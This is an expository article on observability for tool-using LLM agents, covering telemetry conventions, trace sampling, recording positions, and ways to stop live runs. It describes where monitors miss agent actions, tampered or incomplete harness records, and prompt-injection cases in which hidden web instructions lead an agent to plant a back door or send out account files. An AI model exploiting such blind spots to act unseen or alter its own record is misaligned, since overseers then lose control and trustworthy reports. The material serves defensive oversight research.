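# Observability for tool-using LLM agents: token, latency and telemetry monitoring, and remote termination of live agents

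## Agent runs, telemetry and the levels at which a run can be stopped

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent combines such a model with tools and with software that lets it act in repeated steps towards a goal. It can look up an order, send an email or execute a command, and it often works for minutes or hours without a person watching. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the final answer or to a stop. Observability for agents means recording a run in enough detail that people can work out what the agent did. Remote termination means ending a live run with a command sent from outside the process or machine on which it executes.

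Telemetry and termination belong together because agents act faster than people read. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent with no human in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. Preventing the next one requires a record that arrives during the run, a signal in that record that something is wrong, an alarm that reaches a person or program with the power to intervene, a stop command, and a way to check that the command worked. A failure at any of these steps can let the action through.

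*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, recommended seven practices, including a ledger of the agent's actions for the user to read, a second AI system that reviews the first one's reasoning and actions, and the ability to turn an agent off, which it described as crude but critical. A few months later, Chan and colleagues assessed identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They looked mainly to the deployer, the company that runs the agent and serves it to users, to implement these measures because it already has access to the agent's inputs and outputs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covered the systems around agents that complement work on the agents themselves. It described an "oversight layer", which combines a monitor that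 detects when someone should intervene with an interface for doing so, and "rollbacks", which would void or undo an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the strongest convergence on using identity credentials to attribute actions to agents, and rates the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

### The agent loop

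Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first builds a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions, some facts about the computer it is working on, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model receives and generates sequences of tokens, which are units of text represented as whole numbers, each pointing to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The provider's software turns the output tokens back into text. Providers usually charge by the token, so most of them already count tokens.

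The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user without a tool call.

The prompt therefore grows with every step. In Codex, each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the previous one, and the software sends the full history every time so that the server can handle each request independently. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call, including both input and output. Bolin notes that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. To avoid this, Codex compacts the conversation once it passes a certain length, replacing the history with a shorter list of items,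 one of which is encrypted. After compaction, the current prompt is no longer a full record of the run, so overseers who need one must have saved it elsewhere.

The software around the model is now generally called the harness, though writers do not agree on a definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the word for everything the model needs but does not supply itself. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) is stricter and requires four elements while the agent runs: the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters and leaves the context window, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. The control mechanisms matter most for oversight. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines which tools the model may call and when execution may stop. The model can do very little by itself, because its request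 to pay out money, for example, is only text until another program acts on it.

That other program need not be part of the harness. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the prompt includes descriptions of the tools, the model selects one and returns a structured call, and a separate server carries it out. This server may belong to another company. Codex, for example, confines its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a set of restrictions on files and network access, but the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. The harness may therefore have no control over a call once it has passed it on, and shutting down the harness does not necessarily stop work that a tool server has already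 accepted.

### A refund agent

An agent that handles refunds might make three model calls in one run. The first has 2,000 input and 150 output tokens and takes 2 seconds. The agent then looks up the order, which takes 0.5 seconds. The second call has 3,000 input and 200 output tokens, takes 3 seconds, and ends with a request for two tools in parallel. One emails the customer that the refund has been issued, which takes 0.8 seconds. The other waits 240 seconds for a person's approval, then issues the refund in 1.2 seconds. The third call has 3,600 input and 100 output tokens and takes 1 second.

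If the harness waits for both tools before calling the model again and adds no time of its own, the run proceeds as follows.

| Step | Starts (s) | Ends (s) | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model call | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 150 |
| Order lookup | 2.0 | 2.5 | | |
| Second model call | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Email to the customer | 5.5 | 6.3 | | |
| Wait for approval | 5.5 | 245.5 | | |
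| Refund | 245.5 | 246.7 | | |
| Third model call | 246.7 | 247.7 | 3,600 | 100 |

The email and the refund, unlike the order lookup, are side effects, meaning changes that a tool call makes outside the agent. The wait is an approval gate, a point at which the run should pause until a person allows or rejects an action. Here the gate applies only to the refund, so for about four minutes the customer has an email about a refund that has not been made. If the reviewer rejects the refund, the email is false, and neither the agent nor its operator can count on recalling it.

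### Telemetry, monitoring and observability

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about its own operation, and instrumentation is the code or device that produces it. In an agent, much of this code sits in the harness, because every prompt, answer and tool request passes through it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes logging and tracing every step among the harness's functions.

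The basic vocabulary predates LLM agents and comes from running large websites. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common telemetry formats, defines a log as a message with a timestamp, such as a line reading "order lookup started". Logs are easy to produce, but a single line often lacks context, such as which run it belongs to or what triggered the lookup. A span is the record of one timed operation, with a name, times and further details called attributes. The refund agent's second model call would be one span, with its token counts among the attributes (OpenTelemetry has conventions for naming these). A trace links all the spans of one run as a tree of parents and children. The refund run's tree has a root span of 247.7 seconds, with the three model calls and the three tool calls beneath it. A metric is a number aggregated over many operations,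 such as the tokens per minute that all of a company's refund agents consume together. An operator may learn from a metric that consumption has doubled since noon, but not which customer received which email.

Monitoring means watching quantities that somebody chose beforehand, such as the error rate or the length of runs. DZone's *Observability 101* describes observability as the ability to ask new questions about a running service without deploying new instrumentation, and traces the term to control theory, where it refers to understanding a system's internal state from its external outputs. In the refund run, ordinary monitoring would show that no tool returned an error and that one approval took four minutes. It would not show how many customers heard about a refund before anyone had approved it, because nobody set up a chart for that. An analyst could still find the answer from traces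 that contain the start times and the text of the emails, but not from averages alone.

Operators can also monitor a run without keeping a record of it. Chan and colleagues compare real-time monitoring to a messaging filter that deletes harmful messages immediately, whether or not the service stores the chat. Some business customers want monitoring without storage because logs could expose confidential material. But without a record, operators can't go back to answer questions they didn't think of in advance.

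Existing tools do not go far beyond monitoring, according to *Agent System Operations*, a survey of the field by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026). The survey describes an agent that reschedules medical appointments. Its user asks it to keep the old appointment until a new one is confirmed, but the agent cancels first and then fails to find a new slot. A second agent reimburses a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. Every tool call can return a success code in the first case, and every span completes normally in the second. The mistakes concern the order of the steps and the meaning of a receipt, so an overseer who has only durations and status codes will miss both. Recording the content of each step would help but would not solve everything. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) grants that developers can build agents to document their own activity in more detail than a human agent ever would,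 but still considers visibility limited, partly because of agents' speed and scale and partly because the systems remain black boxes.

### Stopping a run

Even with a good record of a run, later repair cannot undo every harmful effect, so some runs need to be stopped while they are live. Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 small tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery, repeating each three times. They planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs, and scored whether the final result was correct separately from whether the agent had avoided unsafe operations. Without intervention, 25% of runs ended correctly and 50% were safe. Repair after a failed run raised correct results to 99%, but the share of safe runs stayed at 50% because some operations had irreversible effects. When a detector interrupted runs as soon as it found an anomaly, 87.5% were safe. In the rest, the harmful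 step had become irreversible before the next check. The benchmark is small, and its detector caught every planted fault without a false alarm, which is much better than anyone should expect in live use, but the finding about repair does not depend on the detector.

People can stop a run at six levels. At the innermost level, someone tells the agent to stop and relies on the model to obey. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers rank graceful shutdown on request above the agent's other goals. The harness can end the loop, whatever the model has produced, by sending no more prompts and executing no more tool calls. An operator can kill the process or switch off the machine running the harness. Network controls can block the agent's connections to outside services. Whoever issued the agent's credentials can revoke them, which may halt one category of action, such as payments, while the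 rest of the run continues. Finally, the company that provides access to the model can refuse further calls, and the loop cannot continue without model output.

The refund run shows why the choice of level matters. Suppose an overseer wants to stop it 100 seconds after the start, while it is waiting for approval. Cutting off the model would not prevent the payment, because no model call is in progress and the run does not need another until the refund has gone through. Revoking the agent's access to the payment system would prevent it if the system checks the credential again when it executes the refund. Killing the harness works if the harness is holding the request back, but if the request is already waiting inside the payment service, a person's approval may still release it. The email went out more than a minute and a half earlier, and no level of stopping affects it.

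Stopping a run can also cause problems by leaving work half finished. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is shut down after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting. They propose that agents prepare a fallback before they begin, such as a script that notifies the two invitees, but they concede that this becomes harder as sequences of actions grow more complex, and that the fallback might itself need an agent. Sometimes a shutdown does more harm than good, as when a malfunctioning agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. For ordinary incidents, they favour letting the deployer or the data centre operator end a run when the user cannot or will not.

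Agents may also start other agents, and a stop then has to reach these sub-agents too. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An operator who has killed a process and watched the loop end therefore cannot yet assume that the run has reached quiescence. This is the state the operator wants, in which nothing the stopped agent started, whether a sub-agent, a queued payment or a command on another machine, can still cause a new side effect.

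## What a trace of an agent run records

An operator first checks the trace of a stopped agent's run to find out what the agent had already started. How much the operator learns depends on which fields the instrumentation filled in and whether the trace viewer recognises their names. OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for telemetry fields. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents and tool calls.

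Two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means, as Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry. Several projects invented their own field names in 2023 and early 2024, and OpenTelemetry has since renamed some of its fields. For example, its attribute list, *Gen AI*, gives `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` as an obsolete name for `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A dashboard that looks for one name in data that uses the other can show zero tokens without reporting an error, and an alarm that depends on the count will not go off.

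### Operations and attributes

Four operations describe most agent runs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent` for creating an agent, usually on a remote service that hosts it, and `invoke_agent` for asking an agent to do its work. A `chat` span records one call to a model, and an `execute_tool` span records one execution of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from VS Code Copilot, a programming assistant, with an `invoke_agent` span at the top and, beneath it, a `chat` span for every model call and an `execute_tool` span for every tool call. By the end of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had added `invoke_workflow` for larger workflows and had defined separate `invoke_agent` spans for agents on remote services and agents that run inside the calling program.

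A trace can record an agent's identifier, name, version and description, along with a conversation identifier that links the messages of one session. It has separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that produced the answer, because a request for `gpt-4` may return an answer from `gpt-4-0613`. If an agent's behaviour changes overnight, comparing the second field before and after may show that the provider switched versions. The provider field is less dependable because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the instrumentation may record OpenAI when another company's model produced the answer.

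Other attributes describe the outcome of a model call. The input token count includes tokens read from the provider's cache of already processed prompt text, so adding the cached tokens to it counts them twice. The finish reason records whether the model stopped because it had completed its answer, reached a length limit, or requested a tool. The error type, such as a timeout or a server's 500 code, appears only if the operation failed. For a tool call, the span can also hold the tool's name and type, an identifier for the call, the arguments the harness passed, and the result.

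A tool call may leave no span. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that one line of code can record every call made through OpenAI's Python library, but the application often executes the tools itself, outside that library. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* therefore encourages developers to instrument by hand any tool calls that the automatic instrumentation misses. An overseer can sometimes detect a missing span. If a model call finished because the model requested a tool, and no tool span follows, either the harness never ran the tool or nobody recorded the tool call.

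### What a conforming trace may leave out

OpenTelemetry gives every attribute a requirement level, which determines whether an overseer can count on finding that attribute in a trace. In the April 2026 version, the levels worked as follows:

| Level | When the instrumentation records the attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | Operation name; provider, on agent and model spans |
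| Conditionally Required | Whenever a stated condition holds | Error type, if the operation failed; agent name and conversation identifier, if available |
| Recommended | By default, though it may leave the attribute out | Token counts, model that answered, finish reason, tool name |
| Opt-In | Only if someone switches it on | Prompts, answers, system instructions, tool definitions, tool arguments and results |

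For a successful tool call, the only attribute these conventions require is the operation name, `execute_tool`. The tool's name is only Recommended. A trace can therefore comply fully and still show only that some tool ran for 0.8 seconds, without identifying the tool or what it was told to do. Most instrumentation records more than this minimum, but only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, unless someone turns on content recording.

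The tool span's list of attributes also contains no agent or conversation identifier, so an analyst follows the link to the parent span to learn which agent ran the tool. If the parent is missing, the tool span may show that a payment took place but not which agent made it.

These definitions may still change. Wang reports that in June 2026, with version 1.42.0, OpenTelemetry moved them from its main collection to a separate repository so that they could develop on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice on the old page directs readers to the new repository and ends maintenance of the old text. The new repository already had 123 open issues in late May. On 21 August, according to Wang, the conventions there still had "Development" status and no official release, and the event for recording message content was still Opt-In. In the April version, the only stable attributes of an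 agent span were the error type and the server's address and port, which also describe other software.

To avoid sudden changes for existing users, OpenTelemetry asks that instrumentation following version 1.36.0 or earlier keep producing the old fields by default and switch to the latest experimental ones only when the user sets an option. So two agents in the same company may record the same kind of model call in different fields for years. Anyone writing an alarm for both has to check which version each follows.

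### The refund run as a span tree

The refund run from the previous section can be recorded as seven spans. The names and identifiers below are invented, and the cached token counts are calculated as if the provider had stored each earlier prompt in full. The common prefix `gen_ai.` is left off.

```
invoke_agent refund-agent                      0.0–247.7 s
│   agent.version = 2.3
│   conversation.id = conv_8841
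│
├── chat model-a                               0.0–2.0 s
│     response.model = model-a-0801
│     usage.input_tokens = 2000
│     usage.output_tokens = 150
│     response.finish_reasons = [tool_calls]
│
├── execute_tool look_up_order                 2.0–2.5 s
│     tool.call.id = call_1
│
├── chat model-a                               2.5–5.5 s
│     response.model = model-a-0801
│     usage.input_tokens = 3000
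│     usage.cache_read.input_tokens = 2000
│     usage.output_tokens = 200
│     response.finish_reasons = [tool_calls]
│
├── execute_tool send_email                    5.5–6.3 s
│     tool.call.id = call_2
│
├── execute_tool issue_refund                  5.5–246.7 s
│     tool.call.id = call_3
│
└── chat model-a                               246.7–247.7 s
      response.model = model-a-0801
      usage.input_tokens = 3600
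      usage.cache_read.input_tokens = 3000
      usage.output_tokens = 100
      response.finish_reasons = [stop]
```

An overseer can tell from this tree which version of the agent handled the request and which model answered. The agent called three tools, and no span has an error type. An email went out four minutes before the refund tool finished, so an overseer might ask whether the agent told the customer too early.

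Nobody can answer that question from the tree, because it contains neither the text of the email nor its recipient. It also lacks the refund amount, so nobody can compare the refund with the order. The tree doesn't show the approval either. OpenTelemetry's list of operations from the end of April has no operation for a person's decision, so the 240-second wait for approval and the 1.2-second payment share one tool span. A slow payment service would have produced the same span. The developer can add a separate span for the approval and record the reviewer's decision in it, but other companies' software may not recognise the added fields.

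With content capture on, the trace would include the recipient and text passed to `send_email` and the amount passed to `issue_refund`. It could also include the definitions of all the tools available to the agent, even those it never used. These definitions would help an overseer judge what else the agent could have done, but OpenTelemetry advises against recording them by default because they can be large.

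Captured content can also matter during the run. OpenTelemetry's standard libraries normally export a span only once it has ended. An overseer who looks 100 seconds into the run will find spans for the first two model calls, the order lookup and the email, but not yet for the refund tool or the run as a whole. The second model call ended at 5.5 seconds, and if its instrumentation captured the model's answer, its span contains the refund request, including the amount. Without the answer, the overseer sees only that the model requested one or more tools, and can't learn from the trace that a payment is waiting until it has gone through.

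Metrics give a coarser view of the same calls. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.client.operation.duration` is a histogram of model call times, which counts how many calls fall into each range of durations. For the refund run, it would record 2, 3 and 1 seconds but not the four-minute approval. A second histogram, `gen_ai.client.token.usage`, records input and output tokens separately, and its input values for this run would be 2,000, 3,000 and 3,600. An operator can filter both histograms by model. They take little storage to keep for every run and help operators spot an unusual hour, but they don't have enough detail to reconstruct a single run.

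### What tracing products add

LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize Phoenix store agent traces and display them to developers. All three can show the text of prompts and answers, let developers rerun a recorded model call with changes, attach evaluation scores and estimate costs. Phoenix uses OpenInference, one of the vocabularies that predate OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. OpenInference data uses the same transport as OpenTelemetry but different names, such as `llm.token_count.prompt` for the number of input tokens. OpenInference instrumentation also records prompts and answers unless the developer hides them, whereas OpenTelemetry's conventions leave them out by default. Two teams that install tracing with default settings may therefore get very different records of similar agents.

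*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of 90 studies, uses a LangSmith trace to show how such a record mixes structured data and free text. The developer wraps the model library and marks functions with short labels. The instrumentation then generates the spans and fills in their type, the model's name and their place in the tree. The user's question, the documents the agent retrieved and the model's messages are free text, which an analyst or another model has to read.

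To repeat a model call, a developer needs the original messages, system instructions, tool definitions and settings, most of which are Opt-In under OpenTelemetry. The answer may still differ. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to make the model's random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result. Repeating a whole run is riskier because the tools would act again. A developer who replays the refund run against live tools would send the customer a second email and perhaps a second refund.

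Evaluation scores come from a person or program that judges the output for qualities such as relevance or correctness. OpenTelemetry has fields for an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation but, as Wang notes, does not perform the evaluation. The label matters because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. OpenTelemetry's list of generative AI attributes has no field for cost, so a product has to multiply token counts by the provider's prices. Its estimate will be wrong if cached tokens are cheaper and the instrumentation did not record them.

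None of these additions shows that the agent had permission to act. The survey puts permission information in a separate category, which covers what an agent could access and the limits on that access, but not the agent's name. OpenTelemetry's attributes include no field for this information. Someone investigating a wrongful refund would have to check the payment system's own records to learn which credential the agent used and what that credential allowed.

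### Storing prompts and tool results

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. The refund agent's prompts contain a customer's name, address and order. If a programming agent reads a configuration file with a password in it, the password appears in the tool result and in every later prompt that includes that result. If the trace captures this content, the password can also leak from the telemetry store, which is often open to more people than the original file was.

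The volume comes largely from repetition: since each prompt normally contains the previous one, a trace that stores every prompt in full stores the beginning of the conversation again and again. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each later one grows by *d*, the prompts of *n* calls add up to

*np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens and growth of 1,000 per call, 100 calls produce 5.15 million tokens of stored prompts, although the last prompt has only 101,000. An operator could save most of that space by keeping just the last prompt, but would then lose whatever the harness removed when it compacted the history. Storing only the new messages at each step avoids both problems, provided that someone can later put them back in order.

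OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content. The default is not to record it. Developers can also record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as testing, where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the telemetry store meets them. For live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it on the span. Engineers can then see durations and errors without access to customers' messages, while an investigator with permission can follow the reference.

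The separate store depends on a hook, a piece of the operator's own code that the instrumentation calls with the messages and the span. The hook can remove a password before anything reaches the store, but it can also remove too much. If it deletes every email address, an investigator cannot tell who received the refund agent's message. OpenTelemetry also permits instrumentation to truncate long messages, which may cut out the decisive instruction. It has not specified how a span should refer to content in another store, so each operator has to devise a scheme and make sure the references still work when someone needs them.

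The operator decides how long to keep the data, within any legal limits. Wang advises settling this, along with where the data may go, what to filter and who may retrieve it, before turning on content capture. Short retention limits the damage from a leak, but an error such as a false refund email may be discovered only when a customer complains weeks later. An operator could delete the text early and keep the rest of each span for longer. An investigator would then still have the order of events, but not what the agent wrote.

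Agents also differ in the kinds of record they export. According to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot sends traces, metrics and events, and has a separate setting for content. OpenAI's Codex exports structured log events and metrics for its requests, tool calls and sessions. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, exports metrics and log events, and its traces are still in beta. If an agent exports only log events, an analyst has to use identifiers and times to work out which model call each tool call belonged to.

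### Sampling and the rare run

Operators with many runs often keep only a sample of the traces. In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. In tail sampling, it holds the spans and decides after more of the run has finished. Both methods save money but can discard a run that an investigator needs.

Suppose an operator keeps a random 1% of traces. A single harmful run then has a 99% chance of leaving no trace. If the same fault occurs in *k* independent runs, the chance of keeping at least one is

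1 − 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>

which is under 10% for ten runs. The fault would have to occur 299 times before the operator had a 95% chance of holding even one example. Such a sample is good enough for estimating the average length of a run, but useless for reconstructing a rare accident.

A head sampler can't do much better, because it has little information when it decides. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span for sampling decisions. For an agent or a model call, these are the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port. For a tool call, the operation is the only one. Because the sampler decides at the start, it can't take into account whether the run fails. An operator who wants to keep every trace that includes a payment has to make the tool's name available at the start of the span, which the conventions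 don't require.

Tail sampling can use a run's outcome to decide whether to keep its trace. It is often set to keep traces that contain an error or that took unusually long. The refund run has no errors, so only the second rule would keep it, because waiting for approval made it long. That rule would also keep every other run that waited for a person. The agent in the previous section cancelled a medical appointment before securing a new one, but every tool call succeeded, so neither rule would keep its trace if it worked quickly. Holding the spans of an agent that runs for hours also takes memory, and a decision at the end comes too late to intervene.

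Operators can reduce the conflict by examining every run but storing only some. OpenTelemetry recommends that instrumentation call the content hook regardless of the sampling decision, so a program behind the hook can inspect all prompts and answers and keep the suspicious ones. This approach depends on the program detecting the problem when it inspects the content.

Some operators may let an agent choose which traces to keep. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system in which several agents help engineers query and chart the telemetry of IT systems. One agent recommends which traces to prune to lower storage costs, and it asks the user before applying a sampling policy. This confirmation is useful, especially if the traces include records of the agents themselves.

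### Joining the traces of several agents

When one agent delegates work to another, a single trace covers the whole run only if the first agent passes the trace's identifier to the second. Every OpenTelemetry span has a trace identifier, shared by all spans in the trace, and its own span identifier. Every span except the root also has its parent's identifier. Within one program, the instrumentation fills these in automatically. When a request leaves the program, the sender has to include the trace identifier and its current span's identifier, and the receiver has to use them as the trace and parent identifiers of its first span. If either step fails, the receiver starts a new trace.

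Suppose the refund agent asks a messaging agent on another server to send the email. If the refund agent passes on its trace identifier and the messaging agent adopts it, the email appears as a branch of the refund run. Otherwise, the refund trace shows a 0.8-second request to another agent, and the email appears in a separate trace with nothing to connect it to the refund.

The IBM system has six agents: one that receives the user's request and distributes the work, three that find, translate and query data, one that draws charts, and the one that recommends pruning. They send each other tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, and reach their tools through MCP. An engineer's question about costs can pass through all six. Siddharth and colleagues instrumented five of the agents with software based on OpenTelemetry that records their model calls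 and tool calls, but each agent writes to its own log. An analyst has to join the logs to follow a question from one agent to the next, and the researchers note that passing the trace context over A2A would let the analyst follow it directly. The uninstrumented agent generates descriptions of new data sources, and its part in answering the question would be missing even from the joined logs.

An analyst can join separate logs by time when a quiet system handles one request, but this is less reliable when agents work in parallel, refine each other's results over several rounds or delegate subtasks further. If two engineers ask similar questions in the same minute, the times may not show which log entries belong to which request. A shared conversation identifier narrows the search. Honeycomb, an observability software vendor, requires one on every span of a conversation so that its product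 can group the traces, whereas OpenTelemetry asks for it only where it is available. Grouping the traces still does not show which agent asked which other agent to act, because the links between parent and child spans record that.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP include a way to pass the trace context to a tool server, based on the World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard. Wang notes that some MCP implementations may not support this yet. The trace identifier also cannot be used to verify the sender, since any program that receives it can copy it. An operator who is stopping a run can still use a joined trace as a first list of the other agents that need stopping, but the list will not include any agent that started its own trace.

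## Where the record is taken and what each position misses

Most of the traces described so far come from instrumentation inside the harness, so the harness records its own work. Such a record can be incomplete even without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per model answer. When a model requests three at once, SWE-agent rejects the answer, asks for a single call, and saves neither the rejected answer nor its own rejection. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent 28 times with one model and found that 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls the model had made. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

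An overseer can take such a second record at a gateway (a server that passes on the agent's model and tool traffic), in the operating system or at the model provider. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent logging and found that most approaches record inside the harness or its framework. Outside records cover activity that the harness misses, but they usually lack context, such as which agent acted. Only a few approaches combine inside and outside records.

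### Four recording positions

| Position | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Could the agent alter the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Prompts, answers, tool calls and results | Spans, metrics and log events, usually with the agent and run they belong to | Processes that a tool starts; work on other servers; anything the harness fails to record | Yes, if its tools can write to the harness or its log |
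| Gateway | Model and tool traffic that the operator routes through it | A log of requests and replies | Local commands; traffic that takes another route | Not if the gateway runs on a machine the agent cannot reach |
| Operating system | Process starts, file operations and network connections; with extra probes, model traffic | Events with a process and a time | Often the purpose of an action; what remote services do with a request | Not without control of the operating system |
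| Model provider | Prompts and answers | The provider's stored copy of each model call | Whether a tool ran; tool results that never return to the model | No, and the operator couldn't either |

Suppose an overseer wants to know what the refund agent has done 100 seconds into its run, while the refund waits for approval. The provider's copy of the second model call contains the requests for the email and the refund. It doesn't show whether the email went out, because the harness returns both tool results to the model only in the third call, at 246.7 seconds. A gateway log would show the email request leaving at 5.5 seconds and whether the harness had already passed the refund request to the payment service. The operating system's record would include the network connections, but not what happened to a request inside the payment company's computers. Operating system records are more useful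 for a programming agent, which does much of its work on the machine where it runs.

Dai and colleagues tested how much an outside record adds. Their software copied all traffic between harness and model into a ledger, along with every process start and file change. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. It counted an entry found only in the ledger as an omission, and an entry found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or a rewrite. The researchers altered one entry in each of 66 records, and the program detected 64 of the changes. Under rules fixed before the runs, it reported no fabrication or rewrite in 84 unaltered records. Language models that read the harness's records without the ledger did worse. In another set of runs, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones, while a second flagged 85% and 42%.

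A copy of the model traffic would not have exposed every false record. In one test, the researchers changed the output of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model, so the model traffic and the harness's record contained the same falsehood. The ledger also held the test's exit code, a number that a process returns to the operating system to indicate success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The exit code would not reveal a change to the rest of the output, though. The study covered five harnesses and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and the comparison may work less well for agents that run for hours.

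### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between an agent's stated intent and its actions on the machine. In its example, an agent asked to tidy up code reads a web page with hidden instructions and inserts a back door instead. A monitor in the harness would report a successful "execute script" call, and one in the operating system would report that a shell, a program that runs typed commands, had written to a file. Neither record alone would show that the write contradicted the task.

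AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence from outside the agent's code. It uses eBPF, which runs small programs in the operating system's core, or kernel, whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel checks each program before loading it, for example to make sure it will finish.

Agents normally encrypt their traffic with the model provider, so a copy taken from the network would be unreadable. But the agent's software has to pass each prompt to an encryption library, and receives each answer from it, in readable form. AgentSight attaches probes to the two library functions that do this, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, so it can copy the prompts and answers without any change to the agent. Other probes capture system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel, such as `execve` to run a program, `openat2` to open a file, and `connect` to open a network connection. A filter in the kernel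 discards events from processes unrelated to the agent.

AgentSight then links the model's answers to the system calls using three signals:

- **Process lineage.** It builds a tree of the processes that the agent starts, the processes that those start, and so on.
- **Time.** It looks for actions within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model answer.
- **Matching arguments.** It checks whether a filename, web address or command in the answer turns up in a later system call.

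A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, receives the linked events and returns an explanation and a confidence score. This analysis runs separately to avoid delaying the agent, so a warning may arrive after the action.

The three signals together cannot always establish cause and effect, although Zheng and colleagues claim that they do so definitively. If two sub-agents receive answers in the same half second and both answers mention the same file, timing and filenames cannot show which answer led to a write. The process tree helps only if the sub-agents run in separate processes.

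The researchers present three case studies. In the first, a programming agent followed a project's build instructions to a web page with a hidden prompt, then sent a file of system accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score because the actions did not fit the task. In the second case, a research agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. AgentSight detected the unusual consumption from the model calls, and the second model identified the repeated tool error as the cause. The third case involved six programming agents and 3,153 events after linking. Some agents were blocked because others had locked files they needed, and the researchers concluded that clearer roles could save time and tokens. These cases show that the method can find quite different problems, but they do not measure how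 often it misses problems or raises false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues also ran Claude Code three times on each of three tasks, with and without AgentSight. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code on a different machine, averaging five runs.

| Task | Without AgentSight (s) | With AgentSight (s) | Added time | Added time in Bao and colleagues' test |
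|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 | 132.33 | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 | 23.64 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a program | 92.40 | 92.72 | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The average slowdown is 2.9% in both tests. The differences between tasks mean little, because network delays and the number of model calls vary from run to run. Bao and colleagues measured an agent running 0.1% faster with one form of monitoring than with none. Still, two teams have found that AgentSight slows an agent by only a few percent, so speed is a weak reason not to record in the operating system.

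### From a shell command to its child processes

When an agent runs a shell command, the harness can record the command, its duration and the output it returns. It generally has no record of the other programs that the command starts. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, followed one such command with their own eBPF monitor. An agent started a script, which started another program and left behind a file that an unrelated script later read:

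```
agent (process 1001)
└── agent_task.sh (1002)       writes intermediate_config.tmp
    └── mv (1003)              renames it target_cpuinfo

file_monitor.sh (1005)         independent of the agent
└── cat (1004)                 reads target_cpuinfo
```

The researchers also traced the agent with Langfuse, which recorded the events in the instrumented application. The trace did not include the process starts or the file operations, and it did not connect the agent to the script that later used the agent's file. An analyst with only this trace would have known that the agent ran a command, but not what the command affected.

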